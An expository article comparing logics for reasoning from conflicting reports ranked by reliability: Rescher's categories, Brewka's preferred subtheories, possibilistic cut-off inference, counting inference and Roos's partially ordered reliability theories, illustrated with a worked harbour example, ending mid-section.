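# Reasoning from sources of differing reliability: prioritised and ordered-premiss logics compared

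## Conflicting reports and the idea of ordering them by reliability

Prioritised and ordered-premiss logics are formal systems for drawing conclusions from sentences that contradict one another. The sentences are typically reports from several sources, such as witnesses, instruments or experts. The user also orders the reports by reliability. When reports conflict, the user sets aside the less reliable ones and reasons from the rest in the ordinary way.

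The approach has roots in both philosophy and computer science. Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, a rewording of a 1992 article, traces it to the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who wanted to formalise reasoning from suppositions that the reasoner knows to be false, such as that Plato lived in the Middle Ages. Supposing this means temporarily giving up some real beliefs, and Rescher sorted beliefs into categories to decide which. Brewka (1989), in *Preferred Subtheories*, used layers of more and less reliable hypotheses to handle default rules, which hold unless something contradicts them. Roos had begun work on a similar system in a 1987 master's thesis, independently of Brewka. Lang (2015), in *Twenty-Five Years of Preferred Subtheories*, finds the idea reused and reinvented in work on reasoning about time, on voting and on the pooling of judgements. One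 branch, possibilistic logic, which attaches to each formula a weight from an ordered scale, has grown large, and Dubois and Prade (2025) survey it in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*.

### Why one contradiction spoils everything

In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics and of introductory textbooks, a single contradiction is enough to prove any sentence whatever. Suppose one source reports that a ship sailed north and another reports that it did not. Write a for "the ship sailed north" and ¬a for its denial, and let k be a sentence about something else entirely, say "the king is dead". The proof takes three lines (∨ stands for "or"):

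1. a, ¬a: the two reports.
2. a ∨ k: from a, since an "or" sentence is true as soon as one of its halves is.
3. k: from a ∨ k and ¬a, since ¬a leaves only the other half.

The same lines also prove "the king is alive" if it replaces k. Logicians call this property explosion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered the argument in the twelfth century, though it is now named after the modern logician C. I. Lewis. Nobody in antiquity seems to have accepted its conclusion, and explosive logic became orthodox only towards the end of the nineteenth century.

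A large store of data often contains contradictions, because someone mistyped an entry or because the data come from several sources, and no general procedure can find them all. A program that reasons classically from such a store may give nonsensical answers even to queries unrelated to the contradiction.

One remedy is to change the rules of inference. In the late fifteenth century the Cologne School rejected the step from line 2 to line 3, and today any logic in which explosion fails counts as paraconsistent. Most of the systems compared here leave all three lines unchanged and instead restrict the premisses, so that a and ¬a never enter the same proof. Whether these systems count as paraconsistent depends partly on how the term is used. The encyclopedia's entry includes one of them in its survey because a contradiction in it does not entail everything. Roos distinguishes his own logic,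 which resolves a contradiction by removing a premiss, from paraconsistent logics, which stop the contradiction from spreading but leave it in place.

### Consistent parts of an inconsistent base

A *premiss* here is a sentence that a source supplies and the reasoner assumes true until a conflict forces the reasoner to give it up. This is weaker than the usual notion, on which premisses are given as true. The *base* is the finite set of premisses as the sources wrote them, before anyone draws consequences from them.

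Take a base of two reports. One neighbour says that last night the shop was open and the lamp in its window was lit. Another says that the shop was shut and the lamp was lit. With o for "the shop was open", l for "the lamp was lit" and ∧ for "and", the base is {o ∧ l, ¬o ∧ l}. A set of sentences is *consistent* if no contradiction follows from it. Each report is consistent by itself, but the pair is not. A *maximal consistent subset* is a consistent part of the base that would become contradictory if one added any further premiss from the base. Here there are two, {o ∧ l} and {¬o ∧ l}. (The empty set is consistent too, but not maximal, since there is room in it for either report.)

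Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, defined two kinds of consequence for an inconsistent base. A sentence is an *inevitable* consequence if it follows from every maximal consistent subset of the base, and a *weak* consequence if it follows from at least one. "The lamp was lit" is an inevitable consequence, while "the shop was open" and "the shop was shut" are only weak ones. Explosion does not return, because no single subset yields both claims about the shop.

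Rescher and Manor thought neither notion was an adequate account of what can be concluded from an inconsistent base. Weak consequence is too broad, since "the shop was open" and "the shop was shut" are both weak consequences. Inevitable consequence is too narrow. Even if the first neighbour was standing at the shop door and the second was looking from a hill a mile away, the inevitable consequences are the same, and whether the shop was open remains unsettled. Rescher and Manor therefore introduced a criterion that prefers some maximal consistent subsets to others, and accepted whatever follows from all the preferred ones. They surveyed several such criteria and listed the handling of mutually inconsistent reports among the uses. The relevant criterion here is reliability.

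The phrase "as the sources wrote them down" matters in the definition of a base because inference of this kind is sensitive to syntax, as Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (2013) point out in *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases*, which first appeared in 1993. Replacing {o, ¬o ∧ l} with {o, ¬o, l} seems to leave the information unchanged, but in the second base the statement about the lamp, l, is a separate premiss and no longer depends on whether ¬o is kept. A logician may see this sensitivity as a defect, but it can also be used to record that someone made two statements rather than one.

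### Giving up the less reliable first

A conflict can involve more than two premisses. *Equipping sequent-based argumentation with defeasible assumptions* (2018) has a standard example with three: p, "if p then q", and ¬q. Any two of them are consistent but all three together are not, so there are three maximal consistent subsets, each of which leaves out one premiss. A set like this is a *minimal conflict*, meaning that it is inconsistent but removing any one member makes it consistent.

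The logic does not determine which member to remove. Rescher (2009), in *The Nature of Apories*, gives the example of a stick that looks bent in water but feels straight, when we ordinarily trust both sight and touch. "Strict logic alone dictates only that something must be abandoned", Rescher writes, and choosing what to abandon takes judgement. Dropping every thesis involved would leave too many questions unanswered. Rescher advises comparing how plausible the theses are and giving up the less plausible ones. He does not claim that this guarantees truth, since the better source can still be wrong.

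To apply the advice, one needs a *reliability ordering*, a relation that holds between two premisses when one is more reliable than the other. Roos requires that no premiss is more reliable than itself, that no two premisses are each more reliable than the other, and that if x is more reliable than y and y is more reliable than z, then x is more reliable than z. The ordering may come from a ranking of the sources or from the ranks that experts give to their own statements. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (1999) distinguish these two cases in *An overview of inconsistency-tolerant inferences in prioritized knowledge bases*.

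A *ranked ordering* meets the further condition that it sorts all premisses into layers, with each premiss more reliable than everything in the layers below it and level with everything in its own. More exactly, whenever x is more reliable than y, every other premiss z is either less reliable than x or more reliable than y. A *partial ordering* may leave some pairs uncompared. Roos illustrates reliability with the example that in daylight our eyes are a better guide to an object's position than our ears. Suppose there is also a map, and nobody knows how it compares with either. Placing the map in any layer would add information, because it would rank the map above the ears, below the eyes, or both. Roos does not require the ordering to compare every pair, since that would presuppose complete knowledge of the premisses' relative reliability, which people do not always have.

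The ordered systems share the principle that when premisses conflict, the less reliable ones should be given up first. A premiss's low place in the ordering counts against it only when it takes part in a conflict. In Roos's logic, one therefore chooses between premisses only after deriving a contradiction.

Benferhat, Dubois and Prade use the term "free base" for the set of premisses that belong to no minimal conflict. They show that these are exactly the premisses that every maximal consistent subset contains. If a premiss belongs to a minimal conflict, the other members of that conflict are consistent, so some maximal consistent subset contains them all and must leave the premiss out. Conversely, if some maximal consistent subset leaves a premiss out, adding it would produce a contradiction, so the premiss belongs to a minimal conflict. Not every system keeps the free premisses, although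 they seem to be the safest part of any base, whatever their rank.

Roos's main example concerns an aircraft on a radar screen. A recognition system identifies the aircraft as a Dakota, an old propeller-driven transport, from its radar reflection, which depends on the aircraft's size and shape. A separate system measures its speed as Mach 1.5, one and a half times the speed of sound. A Dakota cannot fly faster than sound. As in the earlier three-premiss conflict, any two of these sentences could be true together, but not all three. Roos removes the sentence that the plane is a Dakota, because the speed meter is more reliable than the type recogniser.

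The example depends on how certain the fact about Dakotas is, as well as on how the two instruments compare. Roos treats that fact as known, which in effect ranks it above the recogniser too. If an engineer had been less sure of it than of the recogniser's output, the same contradiction would have led us to give up the fact and keep the type. As it is, the measured speed and the fact about Dakotas together imply that the plane is *not* a Dakota, so the reasoner does more than withdraw the identification. If the speed meter had shown a plausible cruising speed, the reasoner would have kept "Dakota", however poor the recogniser, because nothing would have contradicted it.

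### The harbour example

The aircraft case is easy because it has only one conflict, and one premiss in that conflict is clearly the weakest. The systems disagree mostly about messier bases. The following base has six reports about a ship's departure, in four ranks, with rank 1 the most reliable. The three letters have the same rank.

| Rank | Source | Report | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Radar log | The ship sailed north | a |
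| 2 | Harbour master | It did not sail north and it carried grain | ¬a ∧ b |
| 3 | Fisherman | There was fog | c |
| 4 | A letter | The captain was ill | d |
| 4 | A letter | The mate was ill | e |
| 4 | A letter | Neither was ill | ¬d ∧ ¬e |

There are three minimal conflicts. The radar log conflicts with the harbour master's report, and the letter that denies both illnesses conflicts with each of the other two letters. The other two letters are compatible, since the captain and the mate may both have been ill. The fisherman's report is free because it is not part of any minimal conflict.

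If we ignore the ranks, the base has four maximal consistent subsets. Each contains either the radar log or the harbour master's report, and either the two letters that each report an illness or the one that denies both illnesses. All four contain the report of fog. All four also imply that the ship sailed north or carried grain, because the subsets with the radar log imply that it sailed north and those with the harbour master's report imply that it carried grain. It also follows from all four that the captain and mate were either both ill or both well, although none of the letter-writers stated this. This is not much to learn from six reports, and it leaves even the ship's course undecided.

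Ranking the sources by reliability leaves open some questions about what to believe. The harbour master contradicts a more reliable source about the course, but nobody contradicts him about the grain, and he made both claims in one sentence. Nobody disputes the fisherman's report, but he ranks below sources who contradict each other. Reliability gives no reason to prefer one letter over another, and it is not obvious whether two against one should settle the matter.

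Brewka constructs *preferred subtheories* by going through the premisses from the highest rank down, adding each one that is consistent with those already accepted and skipping the rest. *Cut-off inference*, the method of standard possibilistic logic, keeps only the premisses ranked strictly above the layer at which the first contradiction appears. Dubois and Prade note in *A possibilistic analysis of inconsistency* that these premisses are consistent. In *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*, Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues propose *counting inference* as a refinement of Brewka's method. It compares consistent subsets layer by layer according to how many premisses they keep. Roos starts from a partial ordering and constructs, for each contradiction, an argument for removing the least reliable premiss behind it, considering the alternatives separately where the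 ordering does not single one out. Ryan (1991), in *Defaults and revision in structured theories*, uses *ordered theory presentations*, in which a sentence that conflicts with one of higher priority still counts to the extent that the two are compatible. The numerical alternative to these methods replaces the ordering with a probability that each source is right, so that enough weak sources in agreement can outweigh a strong one.

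## Layered bases: three rules for what to keep

Once the premisses are ranked in layers, the reasoner still has to decide which consistent part of the base to reason from. Rescher proposed a rule for this in 1964, and Brewka put it in its usual modern form in 1989. Of the two rival rules, cut-off inference keeps less of the base than the Rescher–Brewka rule does, and counting inference settles some questions that it leaves open.

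### Rescher's modal categories

Rescher's *Hypothetical Reasoning* (1964) deals with suppositions that contradict what the reasoner believes. Roos illustrates the problem with the composers Bizet and Verdi, a pair that W. V. Quine had discussed in 1950. We believe that Bizet was French, that Verdi was Italian, and that compatriots are people who share a nationality. If we then suppose that Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, and nobody can be both French and Italian, we must give up one of the three beliefs. We would not give up the meaning of "compatriot", but we have no reason to give up one of the beliefs about nationality rather than the other.

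To represent this, Rescher sorts the premisses into *modal categories*, M₀, M₁ and so on up to Mₙ, with the premisses we most want to keep in M₀. The sorting may go by whether a statement is necessary, whether we know it, how much inductive support it has or how probable it is. Rescher then builds a consistent set in steps:

1. Choose a maximal consistent subset of M₀ and call it S₀.
2. Add to S₀ as many premisses from M₁ as consistency allows, and call the result S₁.
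3. Go on in the same way through the remaining categories. The last set, Sₙ, is a preferred subset.

"As many as consistency allows" means adding premisses until any further one would cause a contradiction. Counting inference instead requires the largest possible number.

In the example, the supposition and the meaning of "compatriot" go into M₀, and the two nationalities go into M₁. M₀ is consistent, so S₀ contains all of it. We can then add "Bizet was French" or "Verdi was Italian", but not both, which gives two preferred subsets. The first implies that Verdi was also French, and the second that Bizet was also Italian.

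Rescher defines two kinds of consequence. CS consequences (for "compatible subset") follow from every preferred subset, and CR consequences ("compatible restricted") follow from at least one. With a single category, every maximal consistent subset is preferred, so the two kinds become Rescher and Manor's inevitable and weak consequences.

"Both men were French or both were Italian" is a CS consequence of the supposition. This conclusion is weak, but it rules out that both were Spanish. Quine compared two stronger sentences, "if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" and "if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French". The two sound equally good. CR consequence supports both, and CS consequence supports neither.

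The categories often do break the tie. Rescher ranks general laws above particular facts. Suppose an iron key at the bottom of a pond had been made of wood. We have to give up either the law that wood floats or the fact that the key sank. The law ranks higher, so we conclude that the key would have floated.

Brewka takes Rescher's categories to cover every sentence of the language, while Roos takes them to cover the premisses. This makes little difference to the construction, since anyone who has classified every sentence has also classified the premisses and can run the three steps on those alone. But if the steps were run on the whole language, the categories would contain every sentence and its negation, and each preferred subset would have to include one or the other. Each subset would then answer every question, including questions no source had addressed. Roos's description is therefore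 the one that suits reasoning from reports.

### Ranking a claim by its source

Rescher later applied the method to conflicting data. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, his theory of inference for counterfactuals first prompted his coherence theory of truth. He meant coherence as a criterion for deciding which sentences to accept as true, not as a definition of truth. He expected it to be useful for handling historical sources, among other things.

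Such a criterion needs a ranking of the data, and Rescher's *Plausible Reasoning* (1976) derives one from their sources. Welch (2017) gives a short account in *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty*. Rescher assigns each source a number for its reliability, and a claim normally takes the number of the most reliable source that supports it. If sources rated 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 all support a claim, its plausibility is 0.7. Sources include people, memory, sense perception, oral tradition, conjecture and even principles such as simplicity.

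Plausibility in this sense differs from probability. A review of *Dialectics* and *Plausible Reasoning*, signed A.S.C., quotes Rescher as saying that plausibility grades a thesis by an "external or extrinsic standard", namely the standing of its source. In the harbour example, "the ship sailed north" ranks high because it comes from the radar log, regardless of how often ships leave that harbour northwards. Johnson and Blair (1992), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on Rescher's work, read the book as an account of appeals to authority. Such appeals fit the usual models of argument badly, because the authority's word neither entails the claim nor is straightforward inductive evidence for it.

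Under this rule, a claim has the rank of its best source, however many other sources agree. If the radar log had also recorded fog, the report of fog would move up to the first rank, and the fisherman's word would make no difference to its rank. If all three letters had reported that the captain was ill, that claim would still have only the rank of a letter.

Rescher accepted that support can accumulate. Johnson and Blair recall a 1982 talk in which he compared some arguments to a chain, which fails if any link fails, and others to a rope, whose strands together are stronger than any one of them. Taking the maximum ignores this combined strength. That is a reasonable simplification when the less reliable sources merely repeat the best one, but it discards significant support when they are independent of it.

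### Brewka's preferred subtheories

Brewka arrived at layers through work on default rules. He started from THEORIST, David Poole's system, which has only two layers, facts and hypotheses. A *scenario* in THEORIST is a consistent set that contains all the facts and some of the hypotheses. A default is a hypothesis with a variable, such as "if x is a bird, x flies". Each instance counts as a separate hypothesis, so the rule still applies to other birds when one bird cannot fly.

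The standard difficulty starts from the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins are birds. The hypotheses are two default rules, that Tweety flies if Tweety is a bird and that Tweety does not fly if Tweety is a penguin. Each hypothesis is consistent with the facts but the two together are not, so there are two maximal scenarios. We would like to exclude the one in which Tweety flies, because the rule about penguins is more specific, but Poole's system, THEORIST, puts both rules in the same layer. A user can block the rule about birds in the case of penguins. Brewka objects that blocking a default in particular situations is not the same as giving it a lower priority, and that THEORIST has no adequate way to do the latter.

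His remedy is to allow any number of layers. Let the base consist of the layers T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, with T₁ the most reliable. A set S of premisses from the base is a preferred subtheory if it meets this condition:

> For every k from 1 to n, the members of S that come from T₁, …, Tₖ form a maximal consistent subset of T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₖ.

(The symbol ∪ joins sets together, so T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₖ is everything in the top k layers.)

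If we required this only for k = n, any maximal consistent subset of the base would do, and a premiss from the bottom could displace one from the top. Requiring it for smaller values of k as well prevents that. If T₁ contains the facts about Tweety, T₂ the rule about penguins and T₃ the rule about birds, then the facts and the rule about birds form a maximal consistent subset of the whole base. But this subset fails the condition at k = 2, because its only members from the top two layers are the facts, and the rule about penguins could consistently be added to them. The only preferred subtheory contains the facts and the rule about penguins, and from it we conclude that Tweety does not fly.

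Going down the layers and skipping whatever would cause a contradiction, one may take the premisses within a layer one at a time in any order. Every such order produces a preferred subtheory. Every preferred subtheory also comes from some such order, since one can list its own members first within each layer. Roos uses this one-at-a-time description and observes that it also yields exactly Rescher's preferred subsets. Brewka's layers and Rescher's categories are therefore the same construction, and Poole's basic system is the case with two categories. (Brewka's paper has a second version for partial orderings.)

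In the harbour example the procedure starts with the radar log, a. It skips the harbour master's report, ¬a ∧ b, which contradicts the log, and adds the fisherman's report of fog, c. In the bottom layer everything depends on which letter comes first. If either of the letters reporting an illness does, it excludes the letter that denies both, and the other report of illness then fits. If the denial comes first, it excludes both of the others. So there are two preferred subtheories:

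- {a, c, d, e}
- {a, c, ¬d ∧ ¬e}

Both preferred subtheories imply that the ship sailed north, that there was fog, and that the captain was ill if and only if the mate was. Of these, only the ship's course is not already among the plain inevitable consequences of the six reports. The report of fog is a free premiss, so it belongs to every preferred subtheory.

One use of the construction in voting theory is Nicolaus Tideman's ranked-pairs rule, which works on the results of head-to-head contests. Suppose that Ann beats Bob by nine votes, Bob beats Cat by seven, and Cat beats Ann by five. No ranking can respect all three results. Tideman's rule goes through them from the largest majority to the smallest and skips any that would form a circle with those already accepted. It accepts Ann over Bob and Bob over Cat, skips Cat over Ann, and elects Ann. The two accepted results, together with the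 requirement that a ranking has no circles, are the only preferred subtheory if we put that requirement in the top layer and the three results below it in order of size.

Roos applies layers to the effects of actions, following a proposal by Ginsberg and Smith. In the example of a living room, general constraints and permanent facts about the furniture rank above facts about where things currently are, and among the latter, recent facts rank above older ones. Two of the constraints are that a thing can be in only one place and that something on the table hides the picture on the wall. When somebody moves a plant from an air duct to the table, the new fact contradicts two older ones, that the plant is on the duct and that the picture is in view. Both are dropped, without anyone having to work out beforehand that moving the plant would hide the picture.

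Roos's description of the room also shows a weakness of layered bases, which record how reliable a premiss is but not why anyone believed it. The description lists "the duct is blocked" as a separate premiss. Under the constraints, anything standing on a duct blocks it, but an empty duct need not be clear. After the plant is moved from the duct to the table, nothing contradicts "the duct is blocked", so the premiss stays. Likewise, if the fisherman had inferred the fog from the harbour master's remarks, his report would survive the rejection of the harbour master unless somebody recorded the connection.

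Layers also cannot express every preference. Poole's full system includes *constraints*, which eliminate scenarios inconsistent with them, and Roos shows with an abstract example that a reliability ordering cannot always achieve the same effect. Ferry timetables make the example concrete. According to a red timetable, the ferry runs on Monday and not on Tuesday, while according to a blue one, it runs on Tuesday and not on Monday. If we treat these as four separate defaults, two from each timetable, there are four maximal scenarios, because we can follow either timetable for each day. Adding the constraint that the ferry runs on exactly one of the two days leaves only two scenarios, one that follows the red timetable for both days and one that follows the blue.

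No layering of the four defaults produces just those two. If the two defaults about Monday have equal rank, and so do the two about Tuesday, all four scenarios are preferred. If one default outranks its opponent, it is included in every preferred subtheory, and at least one of the two scenarios we wanted is excluded. Roos's result also covers partial orderings. Adding the constraint as a premiss in the top layer gives the right pair, but it then becomes a claim about the ferry from which conclusions may follow, whereas a constraint in Poole's system only eliminates scenarios.

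Roos doubts that his own logic is well suited to defaults because it represents a default as an ordinary "if … then" sentence, which also works backwards. Layered bases have the same problem. From "anyone who has a driving licence may drive" and "Sam may not drive", it follows that Sam has no licence, but Sam may have one and be drunk. This matters less for reports from sources, since a witness who asserts a plain "if … then" sentence is also committed to its backward form.

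### Cut-off inference and the drowning effect

Possibilistic logic gives each premiss a weight between 0 and 1, which is a lower bound on its certainty. Suppose the harbour example's four ranks have weights 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Only their order matters, so 0.99, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 would give the same results.

A conclusion that depends on several premisses has the weight of the weakest. The basic rule of inference, as Dubois and Prade give it, is:

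> From ¬p ∨ q with weight α and p ∨ r with weight β, infer q ∨ r with weight min(α, β).

A conclusion supported by several arguments takes the weight of the strongest one, much as a claim in Rescher's system takes the number of its best source.

A contradiction is a conclusion like any other, so it has a weight as well. The greatest weight with which one can derive a contradiction is the *inconsistency level* of the base. To compute it, one finds the lowest weight in each minimal conflict and then takes the highest of these. In symbols, for a base B:

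> inc(B) = max { min { weight of p : p in C } : C a minimal conflict in B }

For the three minimal conflicts in the harbour example, the weights are:

| Minimal conflict | Weights | Lowest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Radar log and harbour master | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "The captain was ill" and "neither was ill" | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "The mate was ill" and "neither was ill" | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 |

The inconsistency level is therefore 0.7. Cut-off inference keeps only the premisses whose weight is strictly greater than this, which here leaves just the radar log. We learn only that the ship sailed north, because cut-off inference also discards the report of fog, although nobody disputed it.

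Benferhat and colleagues call this the *drowning effect*. Every premiss at or below the inconsistency level is lost, even if it plays no part in a contradiction. They see this as a weakened form of explosion, in which a contradiction makes useless only the premisses at or below its own level.

The effect is even more awkward with defaults. Suppose Tweety's base also contains the rule "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety has wings", in the same layer as the rule that birds fly. The contradiction about flying appears when we reach that layer, so cut-off inference discards the whole layer. Because Tweety is exceptional in one respect, we can no longer conclude that Tweety has any of the other properties birds normally have. Preferred subtheories keep the rule about wings and drop only the rule about flying. Benferhat and colleagues raise the same objection to Judea Pearl's System Z and to the expectation-based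 inference of Gärdenfors and Makinson.

Explosion nevertheless provides a reason for such a cautious rule. If a base yields a contradiction with weight 0.7, it also yields every other sentence with weight 0.7, including "there was no fog". The fisherman supports the fog with a weight of only 0.5, less than the support any sentence gets from the contradiction. On this view, an argument deserves attention only if it is stronger than the arguments that could prove anything.

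One can put the same point in terms of possible situations. Possibilistic logic ranks a situation by the weightiest premiss that is false in it. If that premiss has weight w, the situation's degree of possibility is 1 − w, and lesser violations make no difference. If the ship sailed north, the harbour master's report is false, so the situation's degree is at most 0.3. If it did not, the radar log is false and the degree is 0.1. The most possible situations are thus all those in which the ship sailed north. Some of them have fog and others do not, but they all have the degree 0.3, so the fog is drowned.

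How sensible this is depends on what the ranks mean. A single witness might sort his statements into those he is certain of, those he is fairly sure of and those he merely thinks are true. If two of the statements he is fairly sure of contradict each other, something is wrong with his memory or his judgement of it. That gives us reason to distrust the statements he merely thinks are true, so cut-off inference suits this case well. When the layers stand for separate sources, as in the harbour example, a contradiction gives us no reason to discard what lies below it. The harbour master's mistake about the course is no evidence that a fisherman, who was looking at the weather, was wrong about the fog.

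Another advantage of cut-off inference is that its results do not depend on whether a source puts two claims into one sentence or into two of the same rank. Its results are also safe, in that none of the other rules compared here would reject them.

Possibilistic logicians have also looked for a less drastic rule within their own framework. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (1996), in *Reasoning in inconsistent stratified knowledge bases*, compare possibilistic inference and its extensions with several methods that use maximal consistent subsets or arguments. One extension accepts only *safely supported* conclusions. To test an argument for such a conclusion, one finds the weights of the best arguments for and against each of its premisses. The argument is safe if the lowest weight "for" is higher than the highest weight "against".

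Dubois and Prade show that this is equivalent to deleting the lowest-weight premisses in each minimal conflict from the base and reasoning from what is left. In the harbour example, this removes the harbour master's report, because it conflicts with the log, and all three letters, because the two members of each of their conflicts tie for the lowest weight. The log and the fisherman's report remain, so the fog no longer drowns. Dubois and Prade find it strange that this rule has attracted so little interest, since it yields more than standard possibilistic inference and still never leads to a contradiction.

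Because the repair treats each conflict separately, it can delete too much. Suppose a customs clerk of the third rank had reported that the ship carried no grain. This contradicts the harbour master, who ranks higher, so the repair deletes the clerk's report. But it also deletes the harbour master's report, because of the radar log, so nothing that remains contradicts the clerk. Preferred subtheories avoid this because the procedure has already skipped the harbour master's report when it reaches the clerk's, so it can add the clerk's.

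### Counting inference

Given the letters, preferred subtheories still do not settle whether the captain and the mate were both ill or both well. Benferhat and colleagues break such ties by counting. To compare two consistent subsets of the base, they start at the top layer and find the first layer from which the subsets keep different numbers of premisses. The subset that keeps more premisses there is better, regardless of the lower layers. They then accept whatever follows from each of the best subsets.

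For the four maximal consistent subsets of the harbour example the counts are as follows.

| Subset | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, d, e | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a, c, ¬d ∧ ¬e | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ¬a ∧ b, c, d, e | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ¬a ∧ b, c, ¬d ∧ ¬e | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lower two lose at the first rank, where they keep nothing. The upper two are level until the fourth rank, where the one that keeps the two letters reporting an illness wins by two to one. We conclude that the ship sailed north, that there was fog, and that the captain and the mate were both ill. Benferhat and colleagues call this rule lexicographic because, as in dictionary order, a later rank matters only when all the earlier ones are tied. Even a hundred letters denying the northward course would therefore not have overturned the radar log, which ranks above them.

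Benferhat and colleagues suggest a comparison with diagnosing faulty equipment to explain why numbers should matter within a layer. Suppose a doorbell and a lamp run on the same battery, and neither works. The top layer contains what we observe and how the circuit works. Below it are three premisses of equal rank: the battery is good, the bell is good and the bulb is good. If we keep the premiss about the battery, we have to give up the other two, because a good bell or bulb would work with a good battery. If we give it up, we can keep both of the others. Preferred subtheories treat the two diagnoses alike. Counting inference favours the battery diagnosis, since it requires one fault instead of two.

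Most people would check the battery first, with good reason. Faults in separate parts are rare and mostly independent, so two at once are much less likely than one. The same reasoning applies to reports only if errors in them are also rare and mostly independent. Two letters outweigh a third if their writers reached their conclusions independently and each was about as likely to be wrong as the third writer. If the captain and the mate had agreed to write themselves sick notes, a single deception would account for both premisses, and counting them separately would be misleading. The count also depends on wording. If the third letter had denied the two illnesses in separate sentences, the result would have been a tie.

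Benferhat and colleagues give another argument for counting. Both counting and preferred subtheories avoid the drowning effect, but only counting satisfies *rational monotony*, a condition on when old conclusions should survive new information. This is a reason to favour counting's general behaviour, but it does not make two letters better evidence than one in a particular case.

### How much each rule commits the reasoner to

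For any layered base, any conclusion that follows by cut-off inference also has safe support, any conclusion that has safe support follows from all preferred subtheories, and any conclusion that follows from all preferred subtheories also follows by counting.

The repair keeps every premiss that the cut-off keeps, because it deletes only premisses that have the lowest weight in some minimal conflict. The inconsistency level is the highest of these lowest weights, and every premiss that the cut-off keeps has a weight above it.

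Next, suppose that some preferred subtheory leaves out a premiss p. By definition, p must contradict members of the subtheory from p's own layer or higher ones. Together with p, these members include a minimal conflict in which no premiss is less reliable than p, so the repair deletes p. Therefore, any premiss the repair keeps belongs to every preferred subtheory.

Finally, suppose that a consistent subset is not a preferred subtheory. Then it fails Brewka's condition at some first layer k, so a premiss from that layer could be added without contradicting what the subset keeps from the top k layers. Adding that premiss and dropping everything below layer k gives a new subset with the same counts above layer k and a higher count at k, so the old one was not among the best. Every best subset is therefore a preferred subtheory, and what holds in all preferred subtheories holds in all the best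 subsets.

The rules therefore differ in how much they let us conclude, and for separate sources the cut-off stops too early. Preferred subtheories support more conclusions without assuming that errors are independent. Counting inference adds further conclusions, but these deserve belief only under some such assumption. None of the rules lets us conclude that the ship carried grain, because each treats the harbour master's sentence as a single premiss and rejects all of it when the radar log contradicts half.

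## Partially ordered premisses and arguments for removing them

The rules for layered bases require a rank for every premiss, whereas Roos's logic can use whatever comparisons the reasoner has. Its basic object, a *reliability theory*, is a pair ⟨Σ, ≺⟩, where Σ is a finite set of premisses and ≺ is a possibly partial reliability ordering on Σ. We read x ≺ y as "x is less reliable than y". The ordering may be empty, in which case all maximal consistent subsets count equally.

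A gap in the ordering often does no harm, because one has to choose between premisses only after deriving a contradiction from them. The six harbour reports form fifteen pairs, and their ranks decide twelve of these. Only one of the twelve comparisons affects any conclusion: the radar log is more reliable than the harbour master. The fisherman contradicts nobody, and the letters contradict only each other. But nobody can tell in advance which comparisons will matter, since that depends on which premisses turn out to conflict.

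Roos defines what follows from a reliability theory using *linear extensions*, which are total orderings of the premisses that respect ≺. Each linear extension yields one set of premisses, built as for preferred subtheories by going down the list and skipping any premiss that would cause a contradiction. A sentence follows from the theory if it follows from every such set. With a ranked base, linear extensions differ only within the layers, so the sets are exactly Brewka's preferred subtheories.

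This definition assumes that we can test for consistency at every step, but people usually find contradictions one at a time, often long after they have started drawing conclusions. Most of Roos's article is therefore about a deduction process that starts with all the premisses and withdraws some as contradictions emerge.

### Supporting and undermining arguments

The process produces two kinds of argument. A *supporting argument*, P ⇒ φ, means that anyone who believes all the premisses in the set P may believe φ. An *undermining argument*, P ⇏ φ, means that anyone who believes all the premisses in P must withdraw the premiss φ. In the 1992 article, Roos called them "in-justifications" and "out-justifications".

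We fix one linear extension and start with the supporting argument {φ} ⇒ φ for each premiss φ. Three rules generate the rest:

1. If φ is a tautology (a sentence that is true whatever the facts are), add ∅ ⇒ φ. The empty set, ∅, shows that φ depends on no premiss.
2. From P ⇒ φ and Q ⇒ (φ → ψ), infer P ∪ Q ⇒ ψ. (The arrow → stands for "if … then".)
3. From P ⇒ φ and Q ⇒ ¬φ, find the least reliable premiss η in P ∪ Q. Then infer R ⇏ η, where R contains everything in P ∪ Q except η.

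In the aircraft example, let s be "the speed is Mach 1.5" and k be "the plane is a Dakota". The premisses are s, s → ¬k and k, with k the least reliable. Rule 2 combines the first two into {s, s → ¬k} ⇒ ¬k. This conflicts with {k} ⇒ k, so rule 3 gives {s, s → ¬k} ⇏ k. Anyone who believes the speed meter and accepts that Dakotas cannot fly that fast must withdraw the claim that the plane is a Dakota.

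Roos proves that the rules eventually produce an undermining argument against the least reliable member of every minimal conflict, as long as the process does not put off some possible step for ever. The rules also produce arguments that look alarming. In the harbour example, a roundabout proof that the ship sailed north can bring in the fisherman's report of fog, although the proof does not need it:

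- The log supports a. Since a → (c → a) is a tautology, the log also supports c → a.
- The fisherman supports c, so the log and the fisherman together support a.
- The harbour master supports ¬a. Of the three sources, the fisherman is the least reliable, so rule 3 gives {log, harbour master} ⇏ fisherman.

This would make us withdraw the claim about the fog because of a conflict over the ship's course, much as cut-off inference does. But the argument applies only to someone who believes both the log and the harbour master, and {log} ⇏ harbour master rules out believing both. A reasoner who found the roundabout argument first would withdraw the claim about the fog temporarily and restore it on finding the direct one. Nobody has to check beforehand that each proof uses only the premisses it needs.

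### Putting a premiss back

Withdrawing a premiss therefore cannot mean deleting it for good. Roos illustrates this with three premisses in rising order of reliability:

> α ≺ ¬α ∧ ¬β ≺ β

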